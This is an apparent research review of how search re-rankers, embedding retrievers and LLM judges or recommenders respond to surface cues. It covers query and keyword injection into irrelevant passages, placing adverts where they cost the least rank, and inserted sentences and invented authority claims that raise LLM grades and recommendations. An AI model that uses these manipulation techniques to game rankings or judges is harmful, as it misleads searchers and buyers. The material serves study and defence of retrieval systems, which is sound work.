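- *Dataset transfer* borrows pairs from other research, such as clumsy sentences and corrections by fluent English speakers.

Each pair counts +1 if the model scores the text with the property higher, −1 if it scores the other text higher, and 0 if the scores are nearly equal. Scores are nearly equal if they differ by no more than the median gap between neighbours in a typical top ten. The test result is the average over all pairs.

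An average like this doesn't show how many pairs were ties. In the 2020 version, EPIC, a fast BERT-based ranker that encodes query and passage separately, scored +0.19 for fluency, but 62% of its pairs were ties. The fluent sentence won in about 29% of pairs and lost in about 10%.

The next table gives results from the 2022 version for BM25 and two cross-encoders, one based on BERT and one on the large version of T5. For the edits, a positive number means the edited text scored higher than the original.

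| Property or edit | BM25 | BERT | T5 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent instead of clumsy | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| Formal instead of informal | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| Correct organisation as the answer, instead of a wrong one | +0.01 | +0.07 | +0.38 |
| Correct person as the answer, instead of a wrong one | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.14 |
| Words shuffled | 0.00 | −0.38 | −0.76 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | −0.03 | +0.26 | +0.27 |

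All the neural rankers trained on MS MARCO preferred fluent text to some degree, but the preference was small. It can't be only a matter of spelling, because it remained when both sentences were free of spelling mistakes (+0.07 for BERT and +0.13 for T5 large). T5 large also favoured formal text, while BERT slightly favoured informal text and the smaller T5 showed no significant preference.

The same cross-encoders were very sensitive to wording in general. BERT gave clearly different scores to the two sentences in 82% of paraphrase pairs, and T5 large did so in 88%. Fluency and formality account for only some of this sensitivity, so an author who rewrites a passage at random may raise or lower its score without knowing which.

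To test whether re-rankers favour correct answers, MacAvaney and colleagues took passages that answer a question and replaced the answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another organisation. The T5 model scored the true version higher more often than the false one, presumably because it had learned some facts from its early training on general text. BERT showed little or no such preference, so re-rankers don't reliably use any facts they may have learned. The swaps involved only people, places, nationalities and organisations, so the test doesn't show whether either model would lower a passage's score if a wrong duration replaced the right one, such as "three weeks" for "four days".

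Chance in training also affects these results. The researchers trained the BERT model five times from different random starting points. Across the dataset-transfer tests, which include fluency, the results had an average standard deviation of about 0.095. BERT's fluency score of +0.10 is hardly larger than that, so another training run might have weakened or even reversed it. Agreement between different models is stronger evidence than any single score.

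### Length and added text

Length by itself made almost no difference to the cross-encoders' scores. When two TREC passages had the same relevance grade, the longer one had no consistent advantage under BERT (−0.01) or T5 large (0.00). Results were mixed for news articles and their summaries. BERT tended to score one-sentence BBC summaries higher than the full articles (+0.49), but full *Daily Mail* articles higher than their summaries (−0.26). On CNN articles, some of the five training runs favoured the summary and others the full text.

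The content of the extra text matters more. In the 2020 version, MacAvaney and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to the end of each passage. Among relevant passages, BERT and T5 tended to score the edited version higher (+0.13 and +0.27), while BM25 tended to score it lower (−0.18). Adding likely queries, which another model had generated from the passage, had the opposite effect. Over all passages, BM25 tended to score the expanded text higher (+0.33), while BERT and T5 tended to score it lower (−0.22 and −0.47).

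The first result conflicts with that of Lu and colleagues, whose MiniLM model lowered a passage's score as irrelevant sentences accumulated. The two experiments used different models, and their irrelevant sentences came from different sources. MacAvaney and colleagues added one sentence from a passage graded irrelevant, though such passages may still be close to the query's subject. The MiniLM test used up to five sentences from passages for a random other query. Nobody can predict from these two results whether a given re-ranker will reward irrelevant text, so attackers who insert it have to test it on the model.

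One of the 2020 tests replaced the passage with the text of the query. BERT scored the query higher than the passage in nearly every case (+0.98), even when the passage was relevant (+0.96). T5 favoured the query less strongly, at +0.27 for relevant passages. The polished rice passage opens with the full question. A BERT cross-encoder could well score that sentence alone above the home cook's whole text, although the sentence contains no answer.

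### Several cues at once in the first search

The features of a web page rarely vary one at a time. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested how several of them combine in embedding models. Their texts came from a dataset that marks which sentence of a Wikipedia article states which fact. This allowed them to build pairs of documents that differ in one respect, with 250 queries for each test:

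- *Position.* The sentence with the answer comes first in one document and later in the other.
- *Length.* One document is just the answer sentence, and the other continues with the rest of the article.
- *Repetition.* One document mentions the subject of the query more often.
- *Literal match.* One document spells a name exactly as the query does, and the other uses a variant, such as "Seyhoun" for "Seyhun".
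- *Answer.* Both documents open with a sentence about the subject, but only one of these sentences contains the answer.

The models scored a document higher when it gave the answer early, was shorter, repeated the name or used the query's exact spelling. These effects were often more statistically significant than the effect of containing the answer. Without relevance training, Contriever even tended to score the document without the answer above the one with it.

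Fayyaz and colleagues report t-statistics, which divide the average difference in score by its standard error. With 250 pairs, an average difference of half a standard deviation gives a t of about 7.9. The statistic therefore measures how consistently a model prefers one version, not how many places a document would rise in a real list.

Their last test made models choose between two documents. One was short and repeated the name from the query but didn't contain the answer. The other contained the answer in the middle of unrelated sentences. With the rice example, a text that says "cooked rice" three times and adds that it is popular would compete with a page about bicycles that has the home cook's storage time in the middle. Even the best models chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. The researchers built these pairs to exploit every weakness together, so the figure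 describes a worst case, and we can't infer from it how a re-ranker would order the two documents.

Some of these cues probably affect a cross-encoder's scores less. An embedding model represents a passage as a single vector, so unrelated sentences can dilute the part that answers the query. A cross-encoder can match individual words instead, which fits the weak effects of length in *ABNIRML*. The benefit of repetition should also level off quickly if other cross-encoders work like MiniLM. But Hofstätter and colleagues found that a cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO still scored passages higher when the answer came early.

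### The features compared

The strength of evidence in this table applies to the models in the third column. For most features, these are embedding models or cross-encoders based on BERT or T5. The exception is shared words, whose influence Hagström and colleagues also tested on GPT-4o and commercial re-rankers.

| Feature of the passage | Effect on score | Models tested | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
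| Words from the query, or close in meaning | Raises it; further repeats add little | Cross-encoders, LLM re-rankers | Strong for cross-encoders; indirect for LLMs |
| Rare query words rather than common ones | Raises it more | One MiniLM cross-encoder | Moderate: edits inside the model changed scores |
| Answer near the start | Raises it | Cross-encoder, embedding models | Strong for models trained on MS MARCO |
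| Fluent wording | Raises it slightly | BERT and T5 cross-encoders | Moderate: small effect, same direction in both |
| Formal wording | Depends on the model | BERT and T5 cross-encoders | Weak |
| Correct answer instead of a similar wrong one | Raises it with T5, little effect with BERT | BERT and T5 cross-encoders | Moderate, for names only |
| Short text | Raises it in embedding models; no steady effect in cross-encoders | Both types | Moderate |
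| Irrelevant sentence at the end | Raises it with BERT and T5, lowers it with MiniLM | Cross-encoders | Conflicting |
| Name from the query repeated | Raises it | Embedding models | Moderate: consistent preference, size unclear |

On this evidence, the polished rice passage has two clear advantages with a cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO. It contains every word of the query, and its answer comes in the second sentence instead of at the end. Its second mention of rice should raise its score less than the first. Fluency probably wouldn't favour either passage, since both are in plain, correct English. If the first search uses an embedding model, it might also favour the polished passage for being shorter.

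## What happens when query terms or unrelated text are inserted

The polished rice passage opens with the searcher's question and then answers it. A page about roof repairs could open with the same question and never mention rice again. If a re-ranker moves that page up the list, an irrelevant page has gained rank just by repeating the query.

Someone could also misuse the home cook's passage by copying it, adding a sentence that advertises car insurance and publishing the copy. If the copy ranks about as high as the original, the re-ranker has barely penalised the unrelated text. This failure is harder to notice than the first because the copy still answers the question. The added sentence could also be a false claim.

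Tamber and Lin tested both failures on the TREC queries from 2019 and 2020. In *query injection*, they inserted the whole query into a worthless passage. In *keyword injection*, they inserted only the query's main words, leaving out words such as "how" and "the". The worthless passages were either random passages from MS MARCO or strings of words drawn at random from the same collection. In *sentence injection*, they added one or two random MS MARCO sentences to the passage that a model scored highest for the query.

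They tried insertions at the start, middle and end of the passage, with up to three copies of the query or keywords. To reduce the effect of chance, they used five passages of each worthless type and five draws of random sentences per query. They tested five embedding models, four re-rankers and two LLM relevance judges. The re-rankers were MiniLM, two sizes of MonoT5, and RankT5, another cross-encoder based on T5.

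### The query in an irrelevant passage

The first number in each cell below is the percentage of trials in which a random passage ranked first after query injection, and the second is the percentage in which it ranked in the top five.

| Re-ranker | One copy, start | One copy, middle | One copy, end | Three copies, start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 13.0 / 36.9 | 5.6 / 21.2 | 2.3 / 15.1 | 24.7 / 50.9 |
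| MonoT5-base | 7.6 / 26.6 | 3.7 / 15.3 | 0.0 / 3.7 | 29.3 / 61.2 |
| MonoT5-large | 4.5 / 25.6 | 2.3 / 14.6 | 0.2 / 1.9 | 27.2 / 57.1 |
| RankT5-base | 1.9 / 8.5 | 4.5 / 17.9 | 2.5 / 12.6 | 15.7 / 42.5 |

A passage picked at random from 8.8 million would almost never reach the top five by itself, so the inserted words account for nearly all of these cases. Inserting the query at the start worked best for every re-ranker except RankT5. A second copy of the query helped a lot and a third helped less, which fits the levelling-off that Lu and colleagues found inside MiniLM.

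Keywords alone did almost as well with MonoT5-base when placed at the start of the passage, which then ranked first in 7.2% of trials. An attacker who can guess only the main terms therefore loses little. Strings of random words did better than real passages with every re-ranker except MiniLM. When these strings contained three copies of the query, MonoT5-large ranked them first in 39.0% of trials. Tamber and Lin suggest that the query has more influence when the words around it have no coherent meaning, but they didn't test this.

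Success rates were much higher on some other collections. When one copy of the query was inserted at the start of a random passage, MonoT5-large ranked the passage first in 14.8% of trials on TREC-COVID, 50.8% on the medical collection NFCorpus, 74.6% on the financial collection FiQA, 85.2% on SciFact and 98.9% on Climate-FEVER. The queries in the last two are claims, so inserting one makes the passage state the claim. That may explain the highest rates, but not FiQA's. The 4.5% rate on TREC queries, which resemble the questions MonoT5 was trained on, is a poor guide to the rate on a specialised site.

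Inserting the query helps an already relevant passage far more than it helps a random one. Adding the query to the start of the fifth-ranked passage led MonoT5-large to rank it first in 71.1% of cases. The polished rice passage is in this position, since it contains a real answer and needs only a small advantage over the other passages.

The roof page must also get through the first search. BM25 would probably retrieve it, because it contains every word of the query. A single copy of the query is less effective against embedding models. Four of the five ranked a random passage with one copy at the start in their top five in at most 4.3% of trials. With three copies, all five did so in 34% to 47% of trials. The page doesn't need to reach the top five, though, because a re-ranker often receives 100 candidates.

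### Unrelated text in a relevant passage

For sentence injection, the original passage stayed in the collection, so the altered copy could rank first only by scoring higher than the original. This explains why the first number in each cell is so much smaller than the second.

| Re-ranker | One sentence, start | One sentence, middle | One sentence, end | Two sentences, start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
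| MiniLM | 0.4 / 62.5 | 4.9 / 84.1 | 6.8 / 92.6 | 0.2 / 42.9 |
| MonoT5-base | 0.4 / 57.3 | 4.7 / 84.7 | 16.7 / 96.9 | 0.4 / 34.8 |
| MonoT5-large | 0.0 / 42.1 | 2.3 / 77.1 | 1.4 / 88.0 | 0.0 / 29.1 |
| RankT5-base | 7.2 / 74.4 | 4.9 / 85.4 | 14.2 / 97.3 | 3.1 / 55.9 |

MS MARCO passages average 3.5 sentences, so one more is a substantial addition. Adding one usually lowered the re-rankers' score for the passage, and adding a second lowered it further. But when a single sentence was added at the end, the altered passage stayed in the top five in at least 88% of trials, so a language model that reads the top five passages would still receive it.

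Inserting a hateful sentence hurt a document's ranking no more than inserting a random sentence of similar length. MonoT5-base kept the altered copy in the top five in 68.0% of trials with a hateful sentence at the start, compared with 64.7% with a random one. There is no reason to expect a topical relevance score to penalise hateful text more than other unrelated text.

An attacker can also insert text into a new passage instead of a copy of an existing one. Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o write relevant passages of about 100 words and put a random sentence at the start of each. MonoT5-base ranked these first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 0.4% for the altered copies. Tamber and Lin suggest that the generated passages did well because they were coherent and complete. It probably also helped that the collection had no clean versions of them to rank higher.

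These results help explain why irrelevant sentences raised scores in MacAvaney and colleagues' tests but lowered them in Lu and colleagues' tests. The sentences that raised scores came from passages that a search had found for the same query. When random sentences were added at the end instead, MonoT5-base scored the altered copy above the original in only 16.7% of trials. However, the originals were the passages the model had scored highest, and almost any edit to such a passage might lower its score.

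In *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search*, Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly (2024) added text to the end of each of BM25's top 100 passages for 43 TREC queries and measured how far each passage moved in the ranking. With MonoT5, text from passages graded 0 or 1 for the same query raised a passage by 8.5 places on average, while text from passages about other queries lowered it by 1.9. At least for MonoT5, the effect of an "irrelevant" sentence seems to depend on how closely it relates to the query's subject.

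### Where an advert costs least rank

The same researchers also inserted promotional text. They took five sentences that Wikipedia's editors had rejected as promotional, on subjects such as a vodka brand and a make of motorcycle. They also had Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 write promotional sentences for each passage, using some of its important words. To produce these, an attacker needs the passage but not the query. The table gives the average number of places a passage lost.

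| Promotional sentence | MonoT5, start | MonoT5, middle | MonoT5, end | BM25, anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made | 12.9 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 17.0 |
| Written by Llama 2 for the passage | 9.1 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 for the passage | 8.7 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 10.5 |

Adverts lowered a passage's rank least when they came at the end, and sentences written to suit the passage lowered it less than ready-made ones. Together, these two choices cut the loss with MonoT5 from 12.9 places to fewer than two. ColBERT and Contriever, two rankers that encode the passage separately from the query, also penalised adverts least at the end. BM25's penalty was larger, and it was the same at every position because BM25 ignores word order. None of the adverts raised a passage's rank on average. Some of the generated sentences were clumsy, and one suited its passage's topic but gave dangerous advice,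 recommending vodka to readers who were managing high blood pressure.

Parry and colleagues explain the effect of position by what they call attention bleed-through. An advert that follows a relevant sentence could pick up some of that sentence's relevance through the attention heads. To test this, they placed the ready-made advert directly before or after the sentence most similar to the query. With MonoT5, the passage lost 9.3 places when the advert came before that sentence and 5.6 when it came after.

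The result fits their explanation, but it also fits the preference for early answers that Hofstätter and colleagues measured. An advert placed before the best sentence pushes that sentence further down the passage, while one placed after it does not. In the home cook's passage, the answer already comes last, and an advert at the start would delay it further.

### LLM relevance judges show the reverse pattern

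GPT-4o was almost immune to query injection when Tamber and Lin tested it. It gave none of the random passages a grade of 2 or 3, even with three copies of the query at the start. But when they put random sentences at the start of relevant passages, GPT-4o still gave the top grade to 53.2% of them with one sentence and 55.7% with two. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, gave the top grade to 22.6% with one sentence and 13.2% with two.

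These top grades are errors because, on the judges' own scale, an answer surrounded by extraneous text earns a 2. Tamber and Lin also report that GPT-4o gave a 2 or a 3 to 97.9% of the passages with one sentence, which they count as a success for the attacker under their looser measure. Many of those 2s are correct, so the 53.2% is the better measure of the failure.

The position of the random sentence also affected GPT-4o differently from the re-rankers. GPT-4o gave top grades most often when the sentence came first, and the share fell to about 31% when the sentence was in the middle or at the end. Nobody has explained this. GPT-4o gave top grades to 41.4% of passages with hateful sentences, compared with 63.1% of passages with random sentences of similar length.

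The near-immunity to query words seems to contradict the results of Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, where most of the nine models tested were fooled to some degree. In one test, they put each of 53 queries at a random position in its own passage of 100 random words, and GPT-4 gave the top grade to about 26% of the passages, or about 14.

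The difference could come from the model but not the prompt, because Tamber and Lin used the same prompt. Alaofi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, which was highly resistant, particularly with random words. The prompt still mattered for GPT-4, which made fewer such errors when asked to explain its grade, or to rate separately how well the passage matched the searcher's intent and how trustworthy the page was.

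The two studies also used different kinds of passages and counted different grades. Alaofi and colleagues inserted queries into real passages that search systems had found for the same query, but that both a human assessor and the model had graded 0. This fooled the models more often than random words did, though GPT-4 mostly raised the grade only to 1. Tamber and Lin took their random passages from the whole of MS MARCO, so few would have been close to the query's subject. They also counted only grades of 2 and 3, which would have missed most of the effect on GPT-4.

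Newer judges are still affected. In a preliminary study, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (*The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, 2026) inserted query phrases in eight languages, including Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. They counted a false positive when the judge rated a passage as more relevant than people had. The false positive rate rose from 22% without insertion to 25–31%, depending on the language, for GPT-OSS-20B, and from 26% to 30–38% for Qwen3-32B. The paper also gives lower starting rates of 19% and 23%, so the size of the increase is uncertain. An Arabic phrase shares no written words with an English query, so literal word matching can't be the whole cause.

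LLM judges also overrate many passages that nobody has manipulated. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with human assessors on the TREC queries of 2019 and 2020. The models graded between 45% and 67% of passages higher than the assessors did. They were about as confident when they wrongly called a passage relevant as when they rightly did, so their confidence did not help identify the errors. The researchers also put a single sentence in front of irrelevant passages, which in some versions answered the query without using its words and in others used its words without answering it. The researchers conclude that the judges can be highly sensitive to such surface cues.

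Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, doubt that shared words explain most false positives. They used INEX, a collection of Wikipedia articles in which people had highlighted the relevant text. Of the irrelevant articles near the top of the search results, Llama 3.1 8B judged about 70% relevant and GPT-4o mini fewer than 20%. If shared words were the cause, Llama's estimated probability of relevance should rise with an article's BM25 score, but the correlation was only 0.26 for the 2009 queries and 0.28 for the 2010 ones.

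This is weak evidence against an effect of shared words. All these articles had ranked in the top 100, so most probably shared plenty of words with the query, and a correlation tends to look weak when the cause varies little. Inserting words is a better test of cause because the rest of the passage stays the same. But the INEX result suggests that small judges make many errors for other reasons.

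It is unclear how far these findings carry over to LLM re-rankers. A pointwise LLM re-ranker does much the same task as a judge, but a pairwise or listwise one could compare a passage containing an advert directly with a clean passage. Tamber and Lin did not test pairwise or listwise prompts.

### A possible common cause

Both failures would follow if a re-ranker's score depended mainly on the part of a passage that best matches the query. This is an inference from the results above, and none of these experiments tests it directly.

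Suppose that each sentence gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well it matches the query. The roof page has three sentences that score 0, and the inserted query scores 0.9. The home cook's two sentences score 0.3 and 0.8, and the advert scores 0.

| Passage | Average match | Best match |
|---|---|---|
| Roof page with the query | 0.23 | 0.9 |
| Home cook's passage | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| Home cook's passage with the advert | 0.37 | 0.8 |

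If a model scored passages by their average match, the roof page would rank last and the advert would lower the score, whereas scoring by the best match would rank the roof page first and the advert would have no effect.

Training could encourage re-rankers to score a passage by its best part. An MS MARCO label means that a passage contains an answer, but the rest of the passage can be about something else, so finding the best part would predict the labels well. Ordinary training data also probably contain few passages with inserted queries or adverts. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) adds such passages during training as a defence.

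That explanation is incomplete, because a second copy of the query and the position of an advert both make a difference, and neither would if only the best part counted. The two failures can also change separately. When a random sentence was added to the end of passages, 53.8% of them stayed in the embedding model E5's top five before relevance training and 83.7% after it. But the share of random passages that reached the top five with one copy of the query at the start fell from 18.4% to zero.

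A similar idea could account for GPT-4o's results. If a judge scores a passage by the part that best *answers* the query, inserting the query adds nothing, because a question contains no answer. The home cook's answer of four days would count in full with or without the advert. Researchers could test both versions by having a model score each sentence separately, then checking whether the highest score or the average better predicts its score for the whole passage.

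## Whether signs of authority raise a document's rank

The polished rice passage ends with a claim that food safety experts agree and an update date of September 2026. Either could raise the passage's rank if a model treats it as a sign of a good answer. Four kinds of cue might work this way:

- *Confident tone.* The text states its answer flatly, without "probably" or "in my experience".
- *Claimed expertise.* The text mentions experts, cites studies or describes a clinical trial.
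- *Source metadata.* The system tells the model who wrote the text, or which journal or website published it.
- *Currency and popularity.* A date suggests that the text is up to date, or a sales figure suggests that many people trust the product.

Most of the evidence comes from systems other than re-rankers. Some studies test recommenders, which pick a product or a paper. Others test judges, which assess answers or sources, or answering models, which read several passages and reply to a question. The results may not apply to re-rankers, because the tasks differ. A recommender has to find the best product, so an expert's approval is relevant to its choice, while a re-ranker has to find the passage that best fits the query. Of the studies below, only the one on dates tests whether a cue of this kind affects re-rankers. Metadata such as a famous domain name also can't affect a standard cross-encoder's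 score unless the developer adds it to the input text.

### Answering models and persuasive wording

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, found that authoritative wording had little effect on models answering questions. They had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find web pages supporting each answer. From each page they took the passage of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) that an embedding model scored as closest to the question.

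The model under test then received one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", in both orders, and had to answer from those texts alone. A passage's *win rate* is the share of these comparisons in which the model gave that passage's answer. For Llama 2, the final data covered 238 questions and 912 passages, with each passage compared against at least five passages supporting the opposite answer.

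The passage's similarity to the question, measured with the same embedding model, strongly predicted its win rate for all five models except GPT-4. Word sequences shared with the question predicted win rate more weakly. Reading difficulty and vocabulary size made no difference, while perplexity and positive sentiment had small effects that varied between models.

Correlations like these could have other causes, so Wan and colleagues also had a language model edit the "yes" passages. Compared with a control edit that added a closing line thanking the reader, adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more confident, objective or technical, had no effect or lowered the win rate. (People also try an authoritative tone in generative engine optimisation, or GEO, which means editing pages so that AI answer engines use them more.) The win rate rose after adding keywords,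 a first line that named the question, or a sentence that made the passage's answer obvious, though this last edit makes the text clearer as well as more relevant.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because several style edits rewrote the whole passage and may have removed useful evidence, while the most successful relevance edits only added a line. The models' input contained no web addresses or dates, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of source metadata or recency. All five models date from 2023, and the studies of newer models below used different tasks, so they can't confirm or refute the result.

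Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate from 1 to 5 how convincing each passage was. The ratings were only weakly related to the win rates, so even with the same passages, a model's ratings poorly predicted its own answers.

### Dates in front of passages

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested seven LLMs as re-rankers on 129 queries from the TREC test sets of 2021 and 2022. Each model re-ranked BM25's top 100 passages listwise, in windows of ten. The researchers then put an artificial publication date in front of each passage and had the same model re-rank its own list. The top passage got 1 January 1926, the next got 1927, and so on to 2025 for the hundredth.

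In a second test, four of the models chose between two passages that humans had graded equally relevant. The researchers then added a 1980 date to the passage the model had chosen and a 2025 date to the other, and asked again with the passages in the same order.

| Model | Rise in average year of top ten, 2021 queries | The same, 2022 queries | Pairwise preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.9 | 4.8 | 25.2% |
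| Llama 3 70B | 2.8 | 2.2 | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0 | 2.8 | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.8 | 1.5 | 8.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.2 | 3.0 | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 1.9 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 1.4 | Not tested |

In the first test, one year corresponds to one place in the original list, so a rise of 4.8 years means that the passages in the new top ten came from an average of 4.8 places further down. A single passage could cause this by climbing from 58th place into the top ten and pushing out the tenth passage. The largest move by any one passage was 95 places.

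These figures probably overstate the influence of the dates. The top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates, so any swap with the rest of the list made their average date newer, whatever caused the swap. Some passages would probably have moved even without dates, because listwise re-rankers are sensitive to input order and the second run started from a different order. Fang and colleagues also found that the upper part of the list became newer and the lower part older, with little change in the middle, but random reshuffling would produce the same pattern. Another run with the same date on every passage would show how much of the shift comes from instability.

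The pairwise test is cleaner because the order of the two passages stayed the same, but adding any text to both passages might change a close decision. Researchers could measure this effect by giving the newer date to the passage the model already preferred and counting the reversals. All four models reversed their preferences least often when both passages were irrelevant. Llama 3 70B, for example, reversed 11% of its preferences between irrelevant passages and 30% between passages with a grade of 2, so a date may matter most among the good passages that compete for the top places.

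A date therefore seems able to change how an LLM re-ranker orders passages, though in each model family the larger model's rankings changed less overall. The size of the effect is uncertain, and current models may differ from the seven tested. The polished rice passage also differs from Fang and colleagues' passages in having its date at the end rather than the start.

### Journals, citations and authors' records

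The most detailed evidence on source metadata comes from recommenders. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight LLMs to pick the best of ten computer science papers for a research question. Each model saw every paper's title, abstract, venue (the journal or conference) and citation count, along with its authors' names, institutions and h-indexes. An author has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.

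To find out how much each signal counts, the researchers first ran a pilot with three small open models. They kept one paper's title and abstract fixed and gave it the metadata of each of the ten candidates in turn. From 15,000 such runs, they estimated how strongly each signal affected the chance of a recommendation, and scaled the results to add up to 1:

| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Prestige of the venue | 0.353 |
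| Median h-index of the authors | 0.292 |
| Highest h-index among the authors | 0.187 |
| Citations | 0.137 |
| Prestige of the institutions | 0.031 |

The low weight for institutions means that institutional prestige added little beyond the other four signals. It could also reflect how the researchers scored prestige, using university rankings and their own grades for industry laboratories. The pilot did not include the study's three largest commercial models, so the weights may not apply to them.

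In the main experiment, the researchers swapped metadata between high-authority and low-authority papers, and the recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases. The rate ranged from 22.4% for GPT-5.4 to 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. When they gave inflated metadata to mid-authority papers, 21.7% of recommendations changed.

A recommendation can change without moving towards a more authoritative paper. After the swap, only 40.9% of the changes went to a paper with a higher authority score. After the inflation, 68.2% did, but the models picked papers with inflated metadata only 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked them slightly less often than chance. The models also ran at their default settings, which usually involve some randomness, so the 39.2% includes some recommendations that would have changed without any edit.

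Top-tier papers made up 30% of the candidates. They received 52.1% of the models' recommendations with the true metadata and 32.5% after the swap, so most of their advantage disappeared. Low-tier papers rose from 11.8% of recommendations to 20.2%, almost exactly their share of the candidates. If the models had used only metadata, low-tier papers should have risen well above that share. The models probably used both content and metadata, which favoured different papers after the swap.

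### Telling a model to ignore authority

Jinadu and colleagues also tested two prompts meant to stop this. In the mild one, they told the model to judge only technical contribution and disregard authors' fame, institutions, h-indexes and citations. In the strong one, they told it to ignore every sign of prestige and rely only on the abstract.

With a neutral prompt, 44.2% of recommendations changed after the swap. The strong prompt cut this to 31.4%. With the mild prompt it was 41.9%, a difference from the neutral prompt that could be due to chance. The mild prompt seemed to raise the rate for the three large commercial models, from 21.2% to 26.0% for GPT-5.4, from 27.6% to 32.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26.4% to 28.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. No single increase is statistically significant, but the three together are (p = 0.02).

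Nobody has established why. The mild prompt, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention venue, which was the signal with the most weight in the pilot, so a model that followed the prompt literally could have relied on venue more. Neither prompt did much to counter inflated metadata. With the strong prompt, the rate of changed recommendations fell only from 21.8% to 21.0%.

The prompts changed the models' stated reasons more than their recommendations. The share of explanations that mentioned authority fell from 31.6% to 13.4% with the mild prompt and to 7.6% with the strong one. A developer who checked only the explanations would think the mild prompt had removed more than half the problem, when the recommendations had hardly changed. To test such a prompt on a re-ranker, the developer should alter the metadata and compare the rankings.

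### Expert claims and sales figures in product listings

Sellers can claim expertise and popularity in a product's description, so researchers can use advertising copy to test the effect of these claims without metadata. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three commercial models to recommend skincare products. When one well-known brand competed with nine invented ones, and all the products had the same price, rating and ingredients, the models chose the known brand in all 670 trials.

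The researchers then gave an invented brand persuasive copy and kept the known brand's description neutral. The table shows how often the invented brand won. Without the persuasive copy, it won about 4% of the time.

| Type of copy | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority, such as a clinical trial | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73.3% |
| Social proof, such as praise from users | 7% | 69% | 81% | 50.7% |
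| Anchoring, such as a higher "usual" price | 0% | 34% | 3% | 12.9% |
| Scarcity, such as limited stock | 0% | 32% | 1% | 11.6% |
| Loss aversion, such as a warning about missing out | 0% | 25% | 2% | 9.6% |

Copy that looked like evidence worked far better than sales pressure. Both added text, so extra text alone does not explain the difference. Chu and Hou calculated that the authority copy had the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars in the product's rating. The researchers had invented the trials and endorsements, and the models could not check them.

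The effect of stronger authority claims depended on the model. With GPT-4o mini, the invented brand won 15.0% of trials with subtle claims, 68.8% with moderate ones and 92.5% with aggressive ones. With Claude Sonnet, the rate rose from 13.8% to 55.0% and then fell to 8.8%. Adding social proof to moderate authority claims also lowered Claude's rate, to 21.2%. Claims that looked too good may have carried less weight with Claude, but three levels of intensity are too few to establish how the win rate changes with intensity.

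The advantage also depended on what rivals wrote. The known brand kept only 19.8% of recommendations when one invented brand used authority copy, but 93.8% when all nine did, since the claims no longer set any product apart.

Chu and Hou also ran a small test in which an embedding model searched for products before the LLM chose one. The authority copy raised the product's similarity to the query by only 0.003, so nearly all of its effect came from the LLM's choice. The test had no re-ranker, so it doesn't show whether one would have responded to the copy like the embedding model or like the LLM.

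### The price of a cue

Win rates have a weakness, which is that even a trivial difference can decide every trial when two options are otherwise equal. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, dealt with this by making the product with the cue more expensive. They added one sentence to one of two matched products, raised that product's price in steps of a few per cent and recorded how often the model still chose it. The cue's *price-equivalent* is

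PE = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

where S(g) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the cue when it costs g per cent more. The researchers put each product first in half the trials, because the models tended to choose whichever came first.

These are the results for GPT-4o, as percentages of the price:

| Added sentence | Headphones | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|
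| Best seller with over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Recommended by experts on this type of product | 19.8 | 21.6 |
| Best seller with over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 15.0 |
| Over 1,000 customers | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Few left in stock | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| A printed serial number on the housing | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| People love the product | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The last two rows are controls. A serial number is no reason to buy headphones, yet at equal prices GPT-4o chose the product with that sentence in nearly every trial. It did the same for the product described as a best seller with over 10,000 customers. These win rates don't measure how strongly each sentence affected the choice. A 2% price increase cancelled the effect of the serial number, while the best-seller claim took a 13% increase to cancel, or about $17 on a $130 product. The pairwise date test has the same weakness, because it compared passages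 of equal relevance and so doesn't measure how much better the older one would have to be to win.

The vacuous sentence saying that people love the product was worth no more than the serial number, so GPT-4o didn't respond to just any praise. The authority claim also had to fit the product. A recommendation from audio experts was worth 19.8% on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine.

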